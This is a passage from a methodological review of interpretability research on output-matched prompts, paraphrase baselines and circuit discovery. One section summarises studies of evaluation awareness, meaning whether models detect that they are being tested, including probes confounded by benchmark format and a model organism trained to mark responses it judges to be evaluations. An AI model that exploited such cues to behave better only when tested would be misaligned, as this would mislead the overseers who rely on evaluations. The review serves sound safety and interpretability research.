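Tokenization also determines how much of an answer the model has to produce in one step. After "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 can write 578 as one token, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 write "5", "7" and "8" separately. The final answer is the same, but in the first step Llama 3 has to produce all three digits and the other models only the "5".

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokenization of the question and the answer separately. The numbers were written with the units first, so that each digit of the answer depended only on digits already available. They trained probes to read the digits of the answer from the model's state at the equals sign.

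| Question | Answer | Digits the probes could read at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | Units only |
| One token per number | Separate digits | Units only |
| Separate digits | One token | All three, by the last layer |
| One token per number | One token | All three, by the last layer |

The result depended on the tokenization of the answer, not of the question. If a probe finds the whole answer in one model but only one digit in another, the two models may therefore differ mainly in their output tokens. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69 per cent compared models with different number tokenization without reporting the difference.

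Two prompts can have the same most likely next token in the same model even when their complete answers differ, because the tokenizer can split a longer answer into several tokens. With digits grouped in threes from the left, the answer to "347 + 231 =" is "578", and the answer to "5550 + 231 =" is "578" followed by "1". Both prompts can have "578" as their most likely next token, and the KL divergence between their next-token distributions may also be small, even though "578" completes only the first answer. For arithmetic prompts, the researcher should therefore check that the complete answers match and have the same number of tokens.

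## Differences caused by wording and format

Prompts with equal token counts can still differ in how they are written. In the Lindgren example, a researcher could vary four things:

| Difference | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | Astrid Lindgren was born in | Astrid Lindgren is a native of |
| Register | hey, where's Astrid Lindgren from? | Please state Astrid Lindgren's country of origin. |
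| Layout | A plain sentence | A question with options A to D |
| Language | Astrid Lindgren was born in | Astrid Lindgren föddes i |

Matching outputs controls for none of these differences, because a matching rule uses only the next-token distribution. Both versions in the first row could give "Sweden" a probability of 0.70 while the states at earlier positions differ a lot. Matching does exclude some pairs by accident. For example, the Swedish prompt should lead to "Sverige" and the multiple-choice version to a letter, so neither has a top-token match with the plain English sentence. But the pairs that pass can still differ in any of the four ways.

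Two studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, give some of the clearest evidence that wording and format can strongly affect internal measurements. Neither study matched outputs, so some of the internal differences they found may come from different predictions.

### Benchmark format and evaluation context

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers often test for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. These also differ in format, for example because many benchmark questions list answer options, so the probe might separate them by format even if the model doesn't recognise tests.

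*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested every combination of context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) and format (benchmark or casual). Probes classified the prompts using the last token's state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Context | Format | Source of prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
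|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation | Casual | First lines of dialogues in the MuTual dataset | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment | Casual | First messages in ShareGPT chats | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

Probes are usually trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, so format and context always change together. A probe trained this way classified 94.5 per cent of the reformatted user messages as evaluation, which suggests that it had mostly learned to detect format. Results were almost the same for layers from 8 to 31. Register had much less effect. When Devbunova rewrote user messages in an academic tone but kept their free layout, the probe classified about 0 per cent as evaluation.

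Training on all four groups broke the link between format and context, and the error on reformatted messages fell to 7.2 per cent. However, this second probe may not detect evaluation. The first line of a MuTual dialogue is ordinary conversation, so a model has little reason to treat it as a test. A probe that classifies every such line as evaluation may have learned to recognise the dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reformatted messages, so they may also share a recognisable style. The evidence that the first probe failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the second one worked, and both results come from a single model.

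The length control is also incomplete. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for user messages. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. But prompts with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens, and a list of options may split into tokens quite differently from a chat message. Devbunova did not match the other two groups for length. The reformatted messages were slightly longer and the dialogue lines were shorter.

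Rewriting can also accidentally add content that changes the probe's reading. Some reformatted messages at first contained an answer, and the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94 to 95 per cent, an increase of at least 24 percentage points.

### Thirty-six framings of the same task

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text byte-identical and changed only the description of the situation around it. Six descriptions presented the task as part of an evaluation and six as ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs, or framings. For each framing, Noël subtracted the model's average state under ordinary use from its average state under evaluation to get a direction that should represent being evaluated.

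Two directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two directions from different framings. A single task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks could hardly have brought the different framings' directions closer together.

Noël then scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment. A score of 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect separation. The table shows the scores for three framings in four Qwen2.5 models. All three framings describe the evaluation as a trial that human supervisors are watching.

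| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Service that answers requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who used only the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies disagreed about the sign of the correlation, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

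A correlation across four models could easily be noise. To check this, Noël fitted the trend separately on two halves of the 400 prompts. After a correction for the smaller samples, the slopes for the 36 framings correlated at 0.87 between halves, so each framing has its own fairly stable trend. In the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, too, some framings gave positive trends and others gave negative ones.

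However, the framings also describe different situations, an agent in the middle of a job and an assistant in a private chat, and that difference may justify different representations in a model. The cosine of 0.37 therefore probably overstates the effect of wording alone.

The 400 scoring prompts also had a format problem. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model's activations, separated the two classes with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word "choice" was typical of one class and "message" of the other. Directions built with randomly swapped labels still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores published in one of the earlier studies.

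*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in words that indicate evaluation or deployment. The direction is therefore unlikely to reflect topic or length, but it could still depend on the particular words chosen to indicate evaluation.

### Why more wordings help where more items do not

Noël divided the variance in the scores into parts. Differences between models, after averaging over framings and items (here, the scoring prompts), made up only 0.8 per cent of the total. Almost all the variation came from other choices in the design, so a model's score gives very little information about that model.

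One of the other parts is the interaction between model and framing, which is large when different framings rank the models differently. A made-up case shows it in its purest form:

| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both models and both framings average 0.15, so the interaction between model and framing accounts for all of the variance. More items would make the four scores more precise, but model A would still lead under one framing and model B under the other.

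The general formula gives the reliability of a ranking of models, from 0 to 1:

reliability = V_m / ( V_m + V_mf / k + V_mi / n + V_r / (kn) )

Here *V_m* is the variance between models, *V_mf* the interaction between model and framing, *V_mi* the interaction between model and item set, and *V_r* the remainder. *k* is the number of framings and *n* the number of item sets. More items shrink *V_mi* but do not change *V_mf*, and in the Qwen2.5 models *V_mf* was 13.4 times as large. With one framing and one item set, the reliability was 0.018. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings.

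The number of wordings needed depends on how much the models vary and on the method of analysis. For a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, Noël calculates that an evaluation needs about nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten based on the variation measured in OLMo-2. An analysis that treats the two halves of each framing separately requires 56 descriptions of an evaluation. With the variation measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings is enough unless the number of items also grows. These estimates are rough because they come from only four models per family.

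The 36 framings also contain less information than 36 independently written ones, because they reuse the same 12 descriptions. When Noël treated them as independent, the estimated reliability of the full design was 0.629, but an analysis that accounted for the crossing gave 0.257. The same problem affects a study that combines five openings with four endings and counts the result as 20 wordings.

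In a comparison of output-matched pairs, the two conditions, such as recalling and guessing, take the place of the models. If the internal difference between them changes with the sentence template, adding more names to one template will not average out that variation. Suppose the difference has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across wordings. A single wording could easily give a result near zero or twice the mean. With 16 independent wordings, the standard error of the mean falls to 0.025. A small pilot study can estimate the standard deviation, and that estimate is a better guide than the borrowed figure of nine.

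### Do late layers converge?

Matching outputs constrains the late layers most, so it would be useful to know whether prompts that differ only in form also reach similar states in those layers. Published results on this question seem to conflict.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, wrote the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean formulas and connection matrices. They averaged Qwen3-32B's states over all tokens in each prompt, and the averages formed a separate cluster for each format. In the last layer, format accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance. The researchers conclude that the model never merges the formats.

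Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, found convergence instead. They gave Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat short causal chains in English and Chinese, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and versions with the order of events reversed. They compared the model's states at the end of each chain, using only pairs in which it answered both correctly. In the middle layers, cosine similarity varied by type of pair and was lowest between Chinese chains and their reversed versions. In the final layers, it was relatively high for all types.

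A third pattern appears in Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between English paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. It stayed high through most of the late layers and dropped clearly only at the very end.

The first and third results agree that surface form separates prompts in early layers. Their disagreement about later layers may come largely from using different measures. Acevedo and colleagues checked whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have paraphrases that are close neighbours in the other. Shifting all the representations in one set by the same amount would not affect this measure. Suppose two problems have positions 0 and 1 in one format, and 10 and 11 in another. Format then accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, although the problems have the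 same arrangement in both. A model could therefore keep 15 formats in separate clusters and still arrange the problems the same way within each cluster. The results of Shi and colleagues on reworded questions are consistent with this, since most of the drift was common to all items.

The studies also measured states at different positions. An average over the whole prompt includes every word of the format. The 15 clusters were already distinct before the first layer, where the states contain only the tokens' initial vectors. Prompt lengths ranged from about 250 tokens for Boolean formulas to nearly 2,000 for matrices. Wang and colleagues used one token, but it came before the question, where the model was predicting how the text would continue. The high similarity in the final layers may therefore partly reflect similar predictions about punctuation. Without a baseline from unrelated chains,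 it is hard to judge how high the similarity is.

None of the three studies matched next-token distributions. In the circuit study, accuracy ranged from 100 per cent for Boolean formulas to 12.5 per cent for a format that traces signals step by step. The formats may also require different computations, since a Boolean formula expresses each output directly in terms of the inputs. In the bilingual study, correct answers in different languages begin with different tokens. A close output match would force the final states at the last position to be similar. Separation between states averaged over the whole prompt is not evidence of different mechanisms.

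### Crossing wording with the factor under study

One remedy is to use every wording in every condition, as Devbunova did with format and context. For the Lindgren example, the smallest crossed design has four prompts:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | Astrid Lindgren was born in | Astrid Lindgren is a native of |
| Invented person | Orvil Svenqvist was born in | Orvil Svenqvist is a native of |

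The researcher subtracts the state for the invented person from the state for the real one separately for each wording. Anything a wording adds equally to both states cancels out. If the two difference vectors point in nearly the same direction, the difference does not depend much on the wording. If their cosine similarity is closer to the 0.37 between Noël's framings, a result from one wording is unlikely to hold for the other.

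Subtraction does not remove interactions, such as when a template makes the model rely more on the sound of the name. Circuits can also vary between templates. It therefore helps to develop a probe on some wordings and test it on others. Devbunova's first probe would have passed a test on additional benchmark questions but failed one on reformatted user messages.

Output matching makes a crossed design harder to fill, because the outputs should match in every cell. If 60 per cent of pairs match under each of five wordings, and the matches are independent, only about 8 per cent match under all five. In practice the matches will be correlated, so more pairs will remain, but they may be unusual. A study can relax the rule by requiring a match only within each wording and letting the probability of "Sweden" differ between wordings. The subtraction then still compares states with similar outputs.

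### Measuring a paraphrase baseline

The other remedy is a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much rewording alone changes the model's internal states. Yang, Levy and colleagues similarly used paraphrases to judge changes in output. A difference between two conditions is interesting only if it clearly exceeds the difference between rewordings that presumably use the same mechanism.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) studies how an instruction changes a model's internal states, and checks the effect of wording by replacing the instruction with three paraphrases. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the original instruction was "What emotion does this text express?" The paraphrases changed the states in largely the same way in most layers. The early layers of a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, were more sensitive to wording.

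The paraphrase baseline has to come from the same layer and position as the main comparison. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, a difference that is ordinary for paraphrases in an early layer would be unusual in a middle layer. The paraphrases should also pass the same output-matching rule, because otherwise the baseline includes differences in output and is too high.

The rewordings need to involve the same kind of change as the pairs under study. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and measured how features in eight models responded. In all 27 feature sets they tested, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper changed the features more than small edits to punctuation or words did. They measured the features at text that stayed the same, so new words at that position cannot explain the result. A baseline from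 swapped synonyms would therefore be too low for comparing a plain question with a multiple-choice one.

Shared sentence structure causes the opposite error. Acevedo and colleagues also compared sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". When they compared the last six tokens of each sentence, the similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer, while randomly paired sentences scored 0. The prompts about Astrid Lindgren and an invented Swede share a template, so their states may be closer than those of two paraphrases even if the mechanisms differ. In these made-up distances, the first prompt is always about a real person in wording A:

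| Second prompt | Distance from the first |
|---|---|
| Invented person, wording A | 0.12 |
| Another real person, wording B | 0.30 |
| Invented person, wording B | 0.34 |

The paraphrase distance of 0.30 is more fairly compared with 0.34 than with 0.12, because the pairs that gave 0.30 and 0.34 both change the name and the wording, and only the 0.34 pair also changes from a real person to an invented one. Although 0.12 is well below 0.30, the excess of 0.04 still needs an explanation if it holds across many names and wordings.

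### When the wording is the trigger

Wording sometimes determines which mechanism the model uses, although both remedies treat it as a nuisance. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B to count ten repetitions of "apple". The model answered 14 when the words were separated by spaces, but 10 when they were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. In the failing runs, probes could read the correct count from either early-layer or late-layer states, but an MLP in layer 26 of 28 overwrote it.

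The table shows how much this MLP added to the wrong answer's lead over the right one, in logits.

| Separator | Contribution to the wrong answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Space | 1.75 |
| Comma | −4.13 |
| Line break | −2.13 |
| Vertical bar | −3.13 |

The average of the four is −1.91. A researcher who averaged over separators to remove the effect of format would conclude that the MLP helps the model count and would miss the case where it causes the error.

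The same experiment casts doubt on the paraphrase baseline's assumption that rewording a prompt leaves the mechanism unchanged. Venkatesh also reworded the instruction, and two versions, labelled "how many" and "tally", both led to the correct answer of 10. However, when Venkatesh applied the unembedding to the state entering layer 26, the top number was 10 for "how many" and 8 for "tally". These prompts have a top-token match and the same meaning, but the model may have reached the answer differently. Including them in the baseline would count a possible difference in mechanism as harmless variation. The evidence is weak, with one prompt per version and no match on probability, but it is a reason to inspect the largest distances in a baseline before averaging them.

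A prompt's format may also trigger evaluation awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its response when it recognises an evaluation. The model added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of its responses on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 2.8 per cent on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions to follow. Both are evaluations, so the model seems to rely on whether a prompt looks like a test question. The training may have strengthened this tendency, because Donnelly and colleagues kept only the evaluation examples in which the symbol already appeared. But the original model also mentioned test questions in its reasoning far more often on MMLU (34.5 per cent) than on IFEval (4.0 per cent).

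If a model recognises tests by their format, the format that confounded Devbunova's first probe is also part of what the probe was meant to detect. Removing the format's influence could therefore remove some of the evaluation awareness too. This doesn't make the probe valid, because detecting a format is not the same as detecting a model's belief about it. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes from the original model, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

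When a format might be the trigger, the researcher should make it the factor under study and vary other aspects of the wording. The researcher can then change one part of the format at a time, such as the answer options, their letters or the word "Question". In the counting task, three very different separators each restored the right answer, which suggests that the trigger was the unbroken run of space-separated words. PRISM's prompts need similar care because one of its cues is wording that favours an answer regardless of subject, and a study looking for that heuristic would hide it by averaging over wordings.

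## When an internal difference shows a different mechanism

Suppose the prompts about Astrid Lindgren and the invented Orvil Svenqvist match in output, length and wording, but a researcher still finds a difference in the model's middle layers. The researcher could claim that the activations, the circuits or the computation differ. Each of these claims needs additional evidence beyond what the previous one needs.

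A researcher can show that the activations differ by more than rewording would explain just by comparing the distance between two states with the paraphrase baseline.

To show that the circuits differ, the researcher has to run a discovery method on each kind of prompt and compare the results. These results depend on the method as well as the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either), while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The researcher therefore has to use the same method and settings for both kinds of prompt, and repeat the runs to measure how much the circuits vary by chance.

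Even a reliable difference between circuits may not be a difference in computation, because models often have spare connections. Suppose two connections both deliver the name "Mary" to the final position, and either is enough. A method that removes connections one at a time can remove one of them harmlessly, but then has to keep the other. A tiny change in the prompts can decide which one stays, so the circuits can differ even though the model did the same thing both times. To show that the computation differs, the researcher has to test whether the difference between the circuits matters.

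### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a test on a simple copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target word next.

In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands. Every word was a single lowercase token, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. Each of the five conditions was run with three fresh samples of words on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

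The discovery algorithm, ACDC, removes a connection if replacing its activations with those from a corrupted prompt changes the output by less than a set KL divergence. In the corrupted prompts, random words replaced the repeated ones. The resulting circuits were clearly relevant to the task. Each one did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing its connections from the full model cut accuracy to less than 0.5 per cent.

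The table shows how much the circuits overlapped. It also shows how accurate the circuits from the two rarer bands were on the two more common bands, and vice versa.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
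| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, a statistically reliable difference in every model. But circuits for the same band also varied a lot. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three extractions for the same band. These circuits still worked equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models.

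Most circuits also worked on other bands. The main exception was the common-word circuits in the 1.4B model, which scored 71.7 per cent. The 70M model also had low scores, but these partly reflect its own accuracy, which was only 30 to 67 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the connections in the common-word ones. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This fits their explanation, but the smaller circuits in the 1.4B model still lack something that helps with rare words.

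Connections found in all five conditions recovered 71 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Redundant connections would produce this pattern, because a useful connection is left out of the set common to all five circuits whenever one extraction kept a substitute.

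Another test added the connections specific to one band to this universal core. In the 1.4B model, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the same band. The paper defines these connections as unique to one condition, but adding them closes the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, so the set probably includes every connection outside the core. Even so, the test shows that most of what they contribute is useful for all bands.

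Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands. They copied the final-position state from one prompt into a run on another, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, models above 70M did so at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than the circuit tests because the best layer was often close to the output, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. Copying a state from so late in the model would transfer the answer even if the model had computed the two answers differently.

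Word frequency did affect the activations. When the researchers converted each layer's state into a next-token distribution, the prediction settled at 78 to 90 per cent of the model's depth for rare words and 61 to 72 per cent for common ones. Comparing middle layers could therefore reveal a real difference between prompts that the model seems to handle using the same copying mechanism.

### A control with two known routes

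The same tests would also show no difference in computation if they were too insensitive to detect one. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the rest of the prompt and give the query's partner from a memorised table.

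Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling a group of attention heads damaged copying but not lookup, and disabling the MLPs in the same layers damaged lookup but not copying. The researchers had therefore established, without using circuit discovery, that the two rules relied on different components.

They then ran their usual tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to fresh prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer ratio of −0.056. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are well separated within the model.

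As Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge, the control does not show that two routes running side by side in a large pretrained model would be detected. The two cues also led to different answers. To make output-matched pairs, a researcher could choose prompts where the copied token and the memorised partner are the same. The two prompts would then differ only in the cue and share a correct answer, while the model still used different components. The researcher would also have to check that the probabilities match.

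Another limit is that the main results come from one model family and two tasks. ACDC kept or removed each connection at all positions together, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would appear to share it. The study also did not look for differences between features inside a component.

### Circuits that change with the template

Research on indirect-object sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, initially suggested that one circuit could handle several formats. Earlier researchers had described a circuit in GPT-2 Small that finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the remaining one. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" to the sentence so that both names appeared twice. This procedure should then fail, but the model still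 ranked "Mary" above "John".

When they searched for a new circuit, they found all 26 components and all 110 connections of the old one, plus ten new connections. A version with three Marys added another ten connections. But the outputs changed too. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" fell from 3.48 in the original format to 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three.

The original circuit scored 2.72 and 3.17 on the new formats, better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which disabled everything outside the circuit. This stopped the heads that detect repetition from receiving information about the extra Marys, so the circuit could only suppress "John". A transfer score well above the full model's is therefore a warning sign rather than evidence of a shared mechanism.

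*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method starts with components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it finds which earlier components wrote the information that made the head attend to a particular token, then works backwards to the input. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fall into families based on the order of the names in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, they depend more on wording, such as "working at the" or "commuting to the".

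The study also explains the difference in GPT-2 Small. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item, and a later head uses this mark to find the name. If the answer is the first name, the model uses more general information about parallel structure. The same later head moves the name to the output in both cases.

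This is more specific evidence about computation than low overlap is, but it relies on automatic descriptions of what each head receives. In GPT-2 Small, 63 per cent of these descriptions passed a statistical check. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing the "second item" mark from both kinds of sentence. If the explanation is right, this should lower the answer's probability much more when the answer is the second name.

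*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger structural split in GPT-2 Small. For subject–verb agreement, the templates formed two groups. Their circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between the groups. This is strong evidence that the template affects which circuit the method finds, but weaker evidence that the model computes differently, because spare connections can also make circuits differ.

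Rai and colleagues did test transfer. They varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a circuit for each variant. For variants *i* and *j*, they calculated

shortfall(i → j) = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

A circuit counted as failing to transfer if the shortfall exceeded the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across three models.

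| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Sequence completion is also a copying task, so its nine successful transfers are consistent with the results on word frequency. Indirect-object circuits rarely transferred both ways, which is consistent with the prompt-specific circuits. The studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, and whether changing the prompt changes the mechanism probably depends on the task.

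One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain most of the other. Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms, but it occurred in only 7 of the 136 pairs. Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

A circuit can also transfer between conditions because it contains two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts about boxes and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although each task's own circuit failed on the other task. Of the combined circuit's connections, 15 per cent were also in the addition circuit but not the box circuit, and 55 per cent were also in the box circuit but not the addition circuit. A study of matched pairs should therefore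 find a separate circuit for each condition before testing transfer.

### What prompts share

The size of the units in a circuit also affects how similar two circuits look. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. They took the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its prompts. The table gives results for one of their two methods.

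| Units | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large components recur across the prompts of a task mostly because the model needs them for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. High overlap in heads and blocks is therefore only weak evidence that a matched pair shares a mechanism. Low overlap in neurons is also weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

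Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found better evidence of sharing. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with examples such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. For antonyms, such a head might produce "opposite". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads across 17 tasks.

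They then averaged the heads' activations over many prompts and copied the averages into prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. This makes it unlikely that just any strong activation of these heads would have improved accuracy.

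The heads recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the mechanism may still differ between instructions and examples. The heads were also more active on prompts that the model answered correctly. The model could therefore use the same heads to different degrees on two prompts, which would change its activations and confidence but not the mechanism.

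Of the studies in the table below, none matched individual pairs on the top token's probability or the whole next-token distribution.

| Study | Control over outputs | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | None; the preference for the right name fell | Original circuit on new formats |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Correct answers only | None |
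| Rai and colleagues | Tasks with reasonable accuracy | Circuits in both directions |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | At least 92.9% accuracy in every band for models above 70M | Circuits and states across bands |
| Li and Subramani | Tasks with above-chance accuracy | Removal of one task's circuit during another task |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Correct answers only, when comparing heads | Activations from both prompt styles |

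### Four tests for matched pairs

A study of matched pairs can combine these methods, starting with the test that takes the least work, which is to check whether the internal distance exceeds the paraphrase baseline. If it doesn't, differences in wording are enough to explain the distance.

The circuits for the two conditions should differ from each other more than repeated extractions for the same condition do. Otherwise, the difference could come from chance variation in the search or in the choice of prompts. To check this, the researcher can divide the matched pairs into several samples, find a circuit for each condition in each sample, and test whether circuits from the same condition overlap more than circuits from different conditions.

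Three samples per condition are too few for a convincing test of this kind. There are ten ways to divide six circuits into two groups of three, so a test that shuffles the condition labels cannot give a p-value below 0.1. With five samples per condition, there are 126 ways, and the minimum is about 0.008. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend at least five extractions for models with a billion or more parameters.

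Next, the circuits should fail to transfer. If each circuit works on the other condition's prompts, they may differ only in interchangeable connections. The researcher should test transfer in both directions and use circuits of similar size, since a larger circuit has an advantage. The choice of which connections stay active also matters, because many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the universal core's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, enough to make an incomplete circuit appear to transfer.

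Output matching makes transfer scores easier to interpret, because the full model makes similar predictions in both conditions. But a failed transfer could still mean that the circuits are incomplete, or that the model performs the same computation at different positions.

The last test is an intervention on the supposed mechanism, which should affect the two conditions differently. If the model recalls Lindgren's birthplace but guesses Svenqvist's from the sound of the name, the researcher can disable each route in turn. PRISM's results suggest targeting the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name to block recall. These made-up probabilities of "Sweden" would support the claim:

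| Intervention | Lindgren | Svenqvist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Disable the recall MLPs | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Remove features for Swedish-sounding names | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The researcher needs both interventions. Disabling the MLPs might harm only the Lindgren prompt because that prompt is more fragile. Removing the name features has the opposite effect, which rules out that explanation. Disabling attention heads and MLPs separated copying from lookup in the small transformers in much the same way.

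This last test is also useful when circuits do transfer. In GPT-2 Small, one head can receive different information in two templates, so a circuit that keeps the whole head might work for both even though the model identifies the name differently in each.

### When the tests find no difference

If a study finds no difference, the model may use one mechanism for both prompts, or the tests may have missed a second one. A positive control can help distinguish these explanations if it uses the same tests, a similar number of prompts, and a difference about as subtle as the one the study is meant to detect. Tests that detect a complete switch from copying to lookup may still miss a slightly greater reliance on lookup for one prompt. A researcher could mix copying and lookup prompts in different proportions to find the smallest difference in the mix that the tests detect.

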